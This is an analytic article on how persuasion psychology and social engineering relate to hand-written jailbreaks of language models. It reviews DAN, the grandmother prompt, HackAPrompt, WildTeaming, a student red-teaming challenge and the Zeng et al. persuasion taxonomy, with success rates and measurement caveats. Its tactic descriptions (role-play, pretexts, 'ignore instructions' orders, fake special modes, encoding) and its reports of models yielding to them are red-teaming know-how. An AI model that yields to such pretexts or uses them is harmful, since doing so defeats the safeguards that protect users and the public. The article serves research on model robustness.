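# Social engineering and persuasion psychology in jailbreaks of language models

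## How people are talked into things, and how models are trained to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and every chat assistant runs on one. Some jailbreaks are strings of characters that a computer search found, and they look like noise to a human reader. In many of those that people write by hand, the writer claims to be a doctor or a safety inspector, starts with an innocuous request and asks for a little more each time, or pleads. Fraudsters use the same tactics on the telephone, and workplace security training teaches people to recognise them.

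The resemblance between some jailbreaks and human social engineering doesn't by itself explain why the jailbreaks work. A model might comply with someone posing as a doctor for the same reason a receptionist would, because the prompt got longer, or because the medical setting changed what the request seemed to be about. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what a model's refusal consists of and what psychologists have established about how people are persuaded. In places, they have established less than textbooks suggest.

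### Cialdini's principles

Robert Cialdini, an American social psychologist, sorted the tactics of salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers into six principles. He later added a seventh, unity, in a book he discussed in an interview with the payroll company Paychex (2021). The definitions below follow the one-line versions that Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) used when they turned the principles into prompts in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*.

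| Principle | What moves people | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A sense of duty towards people in positions of authority | A patient finishes the tablets because the doctor said to |
| Commitment | The wish to stay consistent with a first opinion or act | Someone who told friends about the marathon trains in the rain |
| Liking | The pull of people they like | A raffle ticket bought from a friendly neighbour |
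| Reciprocity | The tendency to return favours | A shopper tries the free cheese, then buys some |
| Scarcity | The higher value they put on whatever is scarce | A booking site shows one room left |
| Social proof | The tendency to do what others do | Diners pick the full restaurant over the empty one |
| Unity | A shared identity | A graduate gives money when the caller went to the same college |

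The principles work even when someone fakes the cues, because each cue is a reasonable guide most of the time. Doctors do know more than patients about medicine, and a full restaurant probably is better than an empty one. The list is not complete. A taxonomy that researchers tried on models in 2024 has forty techniques.

Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam use a common definition of persuasion in which the target is free to say no, so it excludes coercion. The most famous experiment on authority, described below, comes close to coercion.

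### Small requests that grow

*Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) reports two well-known field experiments that support the role of commitment in persuasion. They tested the foot-in-the-door technique, which means getting agreement to a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close rereading of the paper, gives the design and the figures.

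In the first experiment, a caller from a "California Consumers' Group" telephoned women in Palo Alto picked at random from the directory. He asked one group to answer some questions about household soaps, and surveyed those who agreed. He asked a second group the same thing, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents for now. He told a third group about the organisation and its survey without asking for anything. Three days later he called all three groups again, along with a control group that had not been called before. This time he asked to send five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify the household products. In the surveyed group 52.8% agreed, compared with 33.3% of the group that was only asked to sign up, 27.8% of the group that only heard about the survey, and 22% of the control group.

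In the second experiment, researchers went door to door asking residents to put up a three-inch sign or sign a petition, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know what each resident had been asked before, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for a week or more. Of the residents first asked to put up the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of those who got one of the other three opening requests and under 20% of the control group. Since a stranger made the second request, loyalty to the first asker can hardly explain the increase.

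Freedman and Fraser's percentages include people who refused the first request. In the telephone experiment, about a third refused it, and none of them agreed to the later visit. Including them is correct because people were assigned to groups at random. Dropping them would have meant comparing the more compliant members of one group with everyone in another, which would have made the technique look stronger than it was. Anyone testing escalation on a model would make the same mistake by counting only the conversations that got past the first step.

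The foot-in-the-door effect is probably a good deal smaller than Freedman and Fraser found in 1966. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but in neither country in 2013. They add that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to find small effects, and that nobody has since found one as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

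### Milgram's obedience experiments

Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, recruited 40 men from around New Haven for what they believed was a Yale study of memory and learning. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", an accomplice, sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The teacher had to give him a shock for every wrong answer, one step stronger each time, using a dummy machine with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts and labels running from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and beyond. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then stopped responding.

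If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set phrases to use in order, from a request to please continue to a statement that the teacher had no other choice. The session stopped only if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went to the end, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. Fourteen psychology students, given a full description of the experiment beforehand, had predicted on average that 1.2% of people would go to the end.

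The 65% figure comes from one of the 23 versions of the experiment that Milgram ran. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 versions in which obedience meant going to the maximum shock and found that 43.6% of 740 participants did so. Obedience varied widely between versions. When another person pressed the switch and the participant only read out the words, 37 of 40 continued to the maximum. Only 4 of 40 did so when two fellow teachers, both accomplices, refused to continue, and 1 of 40 when participants could choose the voltage themselves. In their analysis, explicit direction raised obedience, as did the legitimacy of the person giving it. People followed a scientist more readily than someone who seemed to be another volunteer. The prestige of the building is not among the eight factors they found to matter, although commentators often cite it because obedience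 was lower when Milgram moved from Yale to a dingy office.

The main later criticism is that many participants realized the learner was acting. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) re-examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. This would mean that disbelief inflated the obedience figures. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris disagree in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. Their reanalysis found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications of varying closeness, and ask why people would tremble over shocks they thought were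 fake. Much of this rests on what participants told Milgram's team afterwards, which is weak evidence of what they believed during the experiment.

Drawing on archival work by historians, Lönnqvist (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Pessimism* that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance, that interviewers steered participants towards describing what they had done as obedience, and that the teaching film played down those who resisted. He still accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behaviour. It seems safe to conclude that a legitimate-looking authority who gives direct orders gets more compliance than one who doesn't, but not that people obey at a fixed rate.

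Milgram's teachers faced an authority, but they also raised the shocks in 15-volt steps, starting from one that was barely noticeable. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a recent study in the same tradition, lists the human tendency to continue an activity once begun among the standing explanations of his results. That tendency is close to foot-in-the-door. The headline obedience rate therefore can't separate the effect of the authority from the effect of the gradual increase, and the same problem arises in experiments on models.

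### Noticing the tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what people themselves know about it. Shoppers learn what sellers want and how they try to get it, and they use that knowledge to cope. A buyer who reads "last one in stock" may take it as information about the stock or as a sales technique, and in the second case may think a little less of the shop. This ability to recognise a persuasion attempt and adjust to it is called persuasion knowledge. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe a large body of work that has grown from the idea, in consumer psychology, advertising and elsewhere.

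*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of why people resist, describes reactance as the state of a person who senses a threat to their freedom and wants to restore it. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of climate appeals, explains that attempted persuasion can itself be the threat. Reactance and recognizing a persuasion tactic can occur separately. A blunt order can provoke reactance even though it hides no tactic, and a customer can recognize a sales tactic, find it charming and still buy. The review also names reluctance to change and worry about being deceived as motives for resisting, and neither requires a feeling of lost freedom.

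A second appeal to urgency may add to the effect of the first, or it may reveal the manipulation. More persuasion therefore does not always produce more compliance in people, and whether it does in models needs to be tested.

### Social engineering

Security specialists encountered the same psychology as a practical problem. Social engineering means getting people to give access, information or help by deceiving or pressuring them instead of breaking a technical barrier. It usually relies on a pretext, an invented identity or situation that makes a request look legitimate. Milgram used the word in the same sense when he wrote that he had to devise a pretext to justify the shocks. His pretext was the cover story about punishment and learning.

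Frank Stajano, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, a specialist in confidence tricks, based their principles on scams instead of laboratory studies. The principles are distraction, deference to authority, the herd, the victim's own dishonesty, kindness, need and greed, and time pressure. The herd principle matches Cialdini's social proof, and time pressure resembles his scarcity. Distraction and dishonesty have no counterpart on his list. Scammers exploit dishonesty by drawing victims into something slightly shady so that they won't complain afterwards. Stajano and Wilson were interested in what stops people from checking as well as what makes them say yes.

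A harmless example shows how these persuasion techniques combine. Late on a Friday, a man phones a firm's accounts department to get next week's holiday rota, which he has no right to see and wouldn't get by simply asking. He tells the clerk that he is Sam from IT support and is moving everyone to new phones (the pretext), and that the head of IT wants it finished today (authority). He sympathises about the slow computers (liking) and offers to move her old repair ticket up the queue (reciprocity). He says that the whole second floor is already done (social proof) and that the booking system closes at five (scarcity, or time pressure). He adds that support and accounts are the two departments nobody ever thanks (unity). He asks her to confirm her room number, then her phone model, and finally asks for the rota, saying he needs to know who will be at their desks (foot-in-the-door, which relies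 on commitment).

Suppose a caller says he is Sam from IT and asks a clerk for the rota, which he says he needs for a phone upgrade. Nothing he has said shows that he may have it. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), a study of deception aimed at AI agents, separates who is asking, what evidence supports the claims, and whether anyone has permitted the action. A call like this one runs them together. If the clerk hangs up, rings the number in the company directory, and finds that Sam is real, she knows who he is, but she still doesn't know whether the upgrade needs a rota or whether IT may see it. Checking identity is standard advice, and good advice, but it leaves the questions of evidence and permission open.

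Boots takes his candidate cues from research on human persuasion and from Stajano and Wilson's work on scams. He defines social engineering of an AI agent as a sender's deceptive attempt to exploit the agent's responses to such cues. He does not assume that the agent feels trust or duty. This is a sensible starting point for models in general, because researchers can count changed responses.

### What refusal training does

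A language model is first pre-trained on an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text. Its developer adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The training text includes many examples of people asking, ordering, flattering and insisting, and of others giving in. For this reason, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam hypothesise that models may comply more readily with persuasively structured prompts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but several more mundane explanations predict the same result, so experiments need to be designed to distinguish between them.

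After pre-training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably help or refuse. Refusal training then teaches it to decline harmful requests. Methods vary between developers, but the common pattern has two steps. The developer first trains the model on example conversations in which harmful requests are refused. Then the model produces several replies to the same request, human raters or another model mark the better ones, and further training makes similar replies more likely. At the same time, the developer trains the model to be useful. A model that refused every question containing the word "poison" would not be useful to a nurse or a crime novelist, so the training has to reward answering legitimate requests and refusing harmful ones, sometimes when the two share most of their words.

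Developers cannot supply an example of every harmful request, so the training relies on the model treating a new request like similar ones in its training data. The model's standard for similarity is spread across the same weights that produce all its other behavior, and is not written down anywhere.

This is why refusal is better described as a learned tendency than as a lock. A lock compares a key with a fixed pattern, and the manner of the person holding the key makes no difference. In a model the whole prompt feeds into the calculation: the request itself, but also the tone, the claimed profession and whatever came earlier in the conversation. Any of them can shift how likely a refusal is. Most services also draw the reply partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt may meet a refusal once and an answer the next time. Researchers explain the failures in several ways, among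 them a conflict between the training to help and the training to refuse. (Some services add separate filters that screen what goes in and what comes out. Those are outside the model, and its refusal training doesn't touch them.)

Models vary in how reliably they refuse even undisguised requests. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam sent 520 plainly harmful requests, with no persuasion added, to six openly available models. By their count, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 0.77% of them (about four requests) and DeepSeek-R1 with 21.35% (about 111). Newer models may do better or worse. Because the compliance rate without persuasion is seldom zero and differs widely between models, a result about persuasion means little without it.

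### Scoring a jailbreak

The research mostly uses two measures, which are easy to confuse. The compliance rate is the share of conversations in which the model gives some or all of what was asked, depending on the study's definition. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with the number of tries, even if the prompts don't improve. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, that chance is about 30% for seven attempts and 64% for twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request tends to refuse the next, so the chance usually grows more slowly. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam wrote a version of each request for each of the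 seven persuasion principles and counted the request as a success if any version got through, but they tried the plain request only once. The difference between their two success rates therefore mixes the effect of persuasion with the effect of extra tries.

Equal numbers of tries would remove that problem, but a persuasive prompt is also usually longer and more polite than a bare request, and it supplies context. To find out what the principle adds, a study needs a control prompt that matches the persuasive one in length, tone and context but leaves out the principle.

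Researchers also need a way to decide whether a model complied. A simple method is to search the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Judge models, which are language models that grade whether a reply complied with the request, are now more common. Some judges give a yes or no, while others give a score between 0 and 1 for how much harmful information the reply conveys.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. On the plain requests, Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's keyword-based measure put Meta's Llama 3 at 20.0% and Google's Gemma 3 at 2.12%, which makes Llama 3 look more than nine times as easy to misuse. Their judge model ranked the two the other way, giving Gemma 3's replies an average of 0.095, five times Llama 3's 0.019. The most likely reason is that Llama 3 often left out the stock apologies but still provided very little of use. A judge model can also be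 wrong. It is itself a language model, and a long, confident reply with no useful content may fool it, so careful studies have people grade a sample of the same replies and report how often they agree with the judge.

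## Hand-written jailbreaks from 2022 on, and how much of them is social engineering

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users were soon trading prompts that got past its refusals, mostly on Reddit and Discord. Hardly anyone needed to write code, because they could type a prompt, read the reply, change the prompt and try again. Two prompts that became famous in the first half of 2023 rely on make-believe, but only one contains an appeal that a con artist would recognise.

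### DAN and the grandmother

DAN is short for "do anything now". The user tells ChatGPT to play a character of that name and insists in many different ways that the character doesn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced the earliest copy in their collection to a Reddit post from 8 January 2023. In one widely copied version, the user gives the character points, takes some away for each refusal, and warns that they will point out any break from the role.

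Most of a DAN prompt consists of instructions to play another character. The user doesn't claim to be anyone, give a reason for wanting an answer or appeal to sympathy. A reader familiar with Cialdini might still see the points as a threat and the demand to stay in character as a use of commitment.

Users numbered the versions of DAN as they rewrote it. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried four versions on 40 questions, five times each. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197 and DAN 9.0 in all 200. They attribute the gap to OpenAI having learned to recognise the older prompts. If so, the success rates depended more on how recently someone had reworded the prompt than on how convincing the character was. The rates are also too high for every version, because a quarter of the questions concerned political campaigning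 and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered without any jailbreak.

The grandmother prompt spread in spring 2023, largely through screenshots. The user asks a chatbot to speak as their late grandmother, who used to send them to sleep by describing how to make something dangerous, and adds that they miss her. Appeals to grief work on people, but the prompt also gives the model a role and turns the dangerous instructions into a bedtime story, and either of those changes might be enough by itself. One could find out by testing versions of the prompt that leave out either the death or the story. A screenshot isn't enough to tell, because it shows one success and omits any failed attempts before it.

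The two prompts differ in whether their approach could work on the clerk in the telephone call about the holiday rota. Sam from IT could tell her that his grandmother had just died and hope that she would be kind, but he would get nowhere by asking her to play a clerk who gives rotas to strangers. People sometimes behave differently because of a role, as Milgram's "teachers" did, but Milgram deceived them about what the role involved, whereas the user of a DAN prompt openly presents DAN as a character.

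### Make-believe in the collections

Famous prompts may not be typical, so judging how much jailbreakers took from social engineering requires larger samples. Liu and colleagues assembled an early sample of 78 prompts, collected up to late April 2023 from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted and voted on them. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide, and then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They ended with ten patterns in three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation but not the task. "Attention shifting" changes the task as well, for example to translating or continuing a text. "Privilege escalation" is an attempt to lift the restrictions outright, for example by announcing that the model is in a special mode.

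By their count, 76 of the 78 prompts (97.4%) involved pretending, 14 involved privilege escalation and five involved attention shifting, with some prompts in more than one type. The numbers of attempts they report imply that 70 prompts gave the model a character to play. Only two used the "research experiment" pattern, the closest in the scheme to a pretext. Outside the two topics that ChatGPT never refused, the research prompts succeeded in 90% of attempts and the role-play prompts in 83%, but two prompts are far too few to support a comparison. The collection as a whole clearly had an effect. GPT-4 answered none of 25 plain questions about illegal activities, but it answered about 70% of the same questions inside a jailbreak prompt.

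Jailbreak Chat probably makes pretexts look rarer than they are. Its users shared templates, blocks of text with a gap for the next person's question. A character with no rules can be reused with any question, while a nurse's reason for asking about drug interactions fits only that question. A library of templates will therefore hold few pretexts, even if people use pretexts every day.

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, written between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by how many single-character changes it takes to turn one text into another, and found 131 groups. This method detects copied text. It puts prompts that use the same trick in different words into different groups, so 131 is not a count of tactics.

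The researchers read the prompts in the eleven groups that had nine or more members. Most of these groups rely on invented characters, fictional worlds, narrated answers or a pretended "developer mode". Prompts in one group, which the researchers named "Exception", state that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules, which is close to a pretext. The researchers also compared the jailbreaks with ordinary prompts from the same sources. Most jailbreaks were closest in meaning to requests for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character, so the typical jailbreak resembled role-play more than fraud.

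On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 55 prompts from the eleven groups succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, against 41% for the same questions without a jailbreak. The baseline is high because the questions included topics such as financial advice, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. In a few categories, the jailbreaks lowered the success rate. For example, ChatGPT wrote a series of political campaign emails when asked directly, but refused when the prompt first gave it a persona whose only purpose was to satisfy men's desires.

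*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws its jailbreaks from chat logs rather than from prompts that people chose to publish. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged in two public sets of logs, and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, then used GPT-4 to search the whole set for those tactics and for new ones. The search returned 105,438 instances, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped by similar definition into 5,688 clusters. There are surely far fewer than 5,688 distinct tactics, because GPT-4 was told to look for new ones and the number of clusters depends on how similar two definitions must be to merge.

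The most common themes were role play, coded language, fictional characters and denial of ethical limits. Some tactics also use social pressure. The 35 starting tactics include a polite tone and a noble reason for a harmful request, and GPT-4 found prompts "setting blame for non-compliance", which sounds like guilt-tripping. The list also includes output templates and arbitrary demands about style.

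Several of the example prompts in *WildTeaming at Scale* ask for sexual stories or role-play. Those users want the story itself and aren't using it to disguise another request. Any count of fictional framing in real chat logs will therefore include some people who asked for fiction that the developer doesn't allow.

### Tricks aimed at the machine

Other hand-written attacks use neither storytelling nor charm. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a competition in May and June 2023 in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts against three models. Most of these prompts are not jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the task had little to do with refusal training. The model was set up in an application to do something routine, such as translate a sentence, and contestants had to make it print a harmless fixed phrase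 or a secret key instead.

Several teams extracted a key with an input only two tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Others switched to Chinese to get round a filter that broke words into separate letters. Another trick, which could not be used on a person, was to fill most of the model's length limit, leaving room for only the required phrase.

GPT-4 sorted 1,000 of the prompts by type and agreed with the researchers' labels about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt contained a plain instruction. In its text, the paper lists the second most common type as orders to ignore the earlier instructions, but in a caption it lists prompts that continue from those instructions.

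Schulhoff and colleagues also found that "please" was among the 50 most frequent words but was significantly rarer in the prompts that worked. They conclude that treating a model like a person doesn't necessarily help. This is weak evidence about persuasion, because politeness is not one of Cialdini's principles and the scoring penalised long prompts, which gave contestants who knew the rules a reason to cut spare words. The penalty also discouraged elaborate pretexts, which take a sentence or two to set up.

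### Persuasion as a category of its own

Liu and colleagues' ten patterns have no category for pleading, urgency or citing an expert, so they don't show how common such appeals were. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) includes a persuasion category. The researchers ran a red-teaming challenge, an exercise in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small language model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks ranged from drawing out harmful information to making the model reveal a hidden word. The researchers labelled all 1,364 conversations by hand, assigning more than one technique to most of them, and judged 185 successful.

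| Family | What it covers | Conversations | Share of all | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Roles, stories, games, harmless-looking contexts such as research | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Orders to ignore instructions, avoid refusing or open the reply in a set way | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Distractions, code, mathematics, very long prompts | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
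| Persuasion | Evidence, authority, emotion, urgency, repetition, threats | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | False premises, many bad examples, gradual escalation | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Misspellings, split words, codes, rare languages | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims of administrator rights or a special mode | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Automatic attacks | Strings that earlier computer searches had found | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |
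| No technique | The plain request | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Persuasion did better than the plain request and about as well as make-believe, but the table doesn't support much more than that. The plain request succeeded only seven times, so its rate could easily have come out a few points higher or lower. The students also chose their own tactics for each task, and one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a 48% success rate, so the tactics people happened to try on it will look more effective. Since most conversations mixed techniques, the same success may be counted under both persuasion and role-play. DAN, more than two years old by then, worked in 7 of 22 conversations. The model was a small one from a university project, so the rates are weak evidence about the large commercial models of 2025.

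### Which tactics have a human counterpart

The families in these collections don't separate persuading someone from confusing a machine. The table below sorts the tactics again, by whether they would make sense if used on a person. In the examples, a newspaper's chatbot has instructions not to reveal today's crossword answers.

| Human counterpart | Tactic | What the user does | Comparison with people |
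|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Pretext | Claims to be proofreading the puzzle | A caller claims to be from IT |
| Direct | Authority | Says the editor has approved it | The caller says the head of IT wants it done |
| Direct | Emotional appeal | Says the answers would cheer up her father in hospital | A stranger pleads for a favour |
| Direct | Urgency | Says the prize draw closes in five minutes | A salesman says the offer ends tonight |
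| Resemblance only | Fictional framing | Asks for a story in which someone completes the grid | Like a pretext, except that the user admits it is invented |
| Resemblance only | Assigned role | Asks the chatbot to play one that gives answers away | Like impersonation, except that the target takes on the false identity |
| Resemblance only | Special mode | Announces that the chatbot is in test mode | Like a claim of authority, except that it concerns the state of the machine |
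| None | Encoding | Writes the request in Morse code | A clerk who can read it will treat it like any other request |
| None | Odd format | Asks for the answers as lines of computer code | A new layout doesn't change what a clerk may hand over |
| None | Token trick | Puts stray characters inside the word "answers" | A person reads past the typing error |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one group. People also use coded language with each other, but mainly to keep a third party from understanding, and seldom to persuade the listener. The grandmother prompt combines an emotional appeal from the first group with a role and a story from the second. DAN belongs almost entirely to the second group.

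### How the coding changes the answer

Estimates of how much jailbreaking is social engineering depend heavily on whether role-play is counted. In Liu and colleagues' collection, the share is 3% if only the two research prompts count as social engineering and 97% if all pretending does.

The 18.3% that Giarrusso and colleagues report for persuasion leaves out social engineering that they file under other categories. They put requests that claim to serve academic research or official training under impersonation, as "benign context framing", although a social engineer would call most of these pretexts. They put users who claim to be administrators under privilege escalation, and gradual escalation under data poisoning, although a psychologist would recognise gradual escalation as foot-in-the-door.

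Counting benign context framing roughly corrects for the pretexts. It occurs 51 times alone and 240 times in combination with other techniques. If each occurrence is a separate conversation, persuasion and benign context framing together cover 21–40% of the total, depending on how often the two overlap. Excluding the games and jokes among the 291 occurrences would lower these figures slightly. Broadening the definition to include all role-play and fiction raises the range to 51–69%.

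The narrower count seems better. A pretext gives a false reason to think that a request is legitimate, and a plea puts pressure on whoever receives it, but a story does neither. If role-play counts as persuasion, then every success of DAN becomes evidence that models are open to social influence, when it might only be evidence that they follow instructions to play characters. One argument for the wider count is that a research pretext and a short story both put new words around the same request, and a model may process them in much the same way. Researchers should test that by experiment rather than build an answer into the coding scheme.

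### Borrowed or rediscovered

Counted narrowly, as tactics with a direct human counterpart, social engineering is a substantial minority of what the Sapienza students typed and a very small part of the published templates. Even in those cases, the resemblance doesn't show that jailbreakers borrowed the tactics from psychology. A child can tell one parent that the other has already said yes without having studied persuasion. Jailbreakers could have learned the psychology and applied it, but they could also have found the same tactics by experiment or carried over habits from a lifetime of asking people for things.

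There is good evidence that competitors, at least, found jailbreaks by experiment. On HackAPrompt's practice page, people ran 560,161 prompts, and 7.7% of them succeeded. The three leading teams wrote accounts of their methods, which were mostly tinkering. The winners describe "spending days on trial and error", and the third-placed team wrote that "our primary strategy was trial and error". The runners-up noticed that an extra space, a different kind of quotation mark or a synonym could change the output, so they built software to test such changes faster. Contestants did use some human terms, as when the third-placed team joked that one challenge "seemed to make GPT drunk".

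Some of the tinkering led to social engineering anyway. The winning team had trouble with a challenge in which the model rejected text full of slashes, so they looked for scenarios in which it would accept such text as correct. They tried presenting the exercise as a test, a puzzle and an ethical hacking competition, which a social engineer would call pretexts. They reported finding this approach by watching how the model responded.

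Forum users could arrive at similar prompts by trial and error. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 did so only once, and the researchers take most of them for amateurs. Only 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Prompts that worked spread from site to site and picked up variations, while the rest tended to vanish soon after they appeared. Copying and discarding on this scale can produce a prompt that looks designed on psychological principles, even if none of the people who edited it knew any.

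None of this rules out borrowing, since competitors working under a length penalty are not typical jailbreakers, and Shen and colleagues do mention psychological theories among the techniques in circulation. Schulhoff and colleagues compare attacking a model with social engineering a person, but they do so to suggest that a model, like a brain, may not be patchable the way a software bug is. The comparison doesn't concern where attackers got their ideas. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied more directly how people create jailbreak prompts, by watching 92 participants of varied expertise at work. To separate borrowing from rediscovery, such a study would also have to establish what each participant already knew about persuasion.

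The people who clearly borrowed from persuasion psychology were researchers. Zeng and colleagues in 2024, and Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam in 2025, started from lists of persuasion techniques and wrote prompts to fit them. Collections of users' prompts seldom record where the users got their ideas.

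## The first persuasion taxonomy tested on models, 2024

In November 2023, Li and colleagues cited Milgram's obedience experiments as the inspiration for their jailbreak DeepInception. It asks a model to write stories within stories, so it is closer to fictional framing than to an order from an authority.

Two months later, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used social science much more thoroughly in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They compiled a list of persuasion techniques, trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests with each of them, and sent the rewrites to chat models made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In their best-known result, the rewrites succeeded on at least 92% of the requests with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure allows up to 400 attempts per request, so it doesn't measure how often a single attempt at persuasion succeeds.

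### Forty techniques

The list has 40 techniques, grouped into broader strategies. In the January preprint, Zeng and colleagues say there are 13 strategies, and later papers such as the one by Giarrusso and colleagues repeat that number. But the preprint's table lists 15, and the conference version from August 2024 corrects the count.

Zeng and colleagues drew the techniques from 20 works in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, and published a chart that links each technique to its sources. A 2004 review by Cialdini and Noah Goldstein is a source for 13 of the 40 techniques. The list includes some of Cialdini's principles, such as social proof and two kinds of scarcity, but others have changed meaning. "Reciprocity" here means adapting to the other person's way of speaking, while Cialdini's sense, returning favours, is closer to a separate technique called "favor".

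The change matters most for authority. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which reuses the list, defines "authority endorsement" as citing a trustworthy source, such as a major news outlet, in support of a claim, and lists "expert endorsement" separately. Citing a newspaper article is different from giving orders, as Milgram's experimenter did when he stood in the room and told people to continue. The success of a prompt that cites one is therefore weak evidence about obedience.

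Each entry on the list has a name, a definition and an example in which someone urges a smoker to quit. "Logical appeal" means using logic or reasoning to influence people, not necessarily with much information. In its example, the speaker names the diseases that smoking makes more likely, says that each cigarette takes 11 minutes off a life, and asks the smoker to make the logical choice. Neither logical appeal nor the entry next to it, evidence-based persuasion, corresponds to any of Cialdini's seven principles.

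Zeng and colleagues classify 31 of the techniques as ethical and nine as unethical, depending on whether they harm the person being persuaded. The unethical ones include threats, false promises, misrepresentation and rumours. The 2026 paper uses the same division but splits one unethical technique into three, making 11 unethical techniques.

The labels don't describe the jailbreak prompts very well. The taxonomy labels expert endorsement as ethical, but when the researchers had GPT-4 write sample prompts, they told it to make up detailed references wherever a technique called for an authority or data, which is deceptive. Appeals to guilt and fear are also labeled ethical.

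The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite requests in bulk, because GPT-4 sometimes refused or replaced the harmful question with a harmless one. The trained model took a plain request and the name of a technique and returned a persuasive version. If the request is again for the newspaper chatbot's crossword answers, a logical appeal might be that people learn new words by checking a finished grid, and an authority endorsement might be a magazine article that recommends crosswords for the memory.

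Three people read 240 of the rewrites and judged that 223 (92.9%) used the intended technique. They also looked for make-believe, which the researchers wanted to keep separate from persuasion. The model had to take on a persona in 24 rewrites, the writer adopted one in 21, and 19 set up an imaginary world. The paper reports that each kind made up 10% or less of the sample, but between 10% and 27% of the rewrites contained at least one, depending on how much the three overlap. Zeng and colleagues accept that some make-believe is natural, since people who misrepresent themselves have to pretend to be somebody.

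### The scan of GPT-3.5

The first experiment tested all 40 techniques on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. OpenAI's usage policies listed 14 kinds of forbidden use at the time, and GPT-4 wrote three requests for each, 42 in all. The rewriter then produced 20 versions of every request with every technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-4 was also the judge model and scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a success.

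For the scan, Zeng and colleagues report the share of prompts that succeeded, so extra attempts could not inflate the result. The scan is therefore better evidence about persuasion than the more famous second experiment.

GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% on some topics, while threats did poorly. Requests about fraud and other illegal activity got through most easily. Requests about hate, harassment and violence succeeded less often, possibly because developers had clearer guidelines for those topics, but no topic was completely safe.

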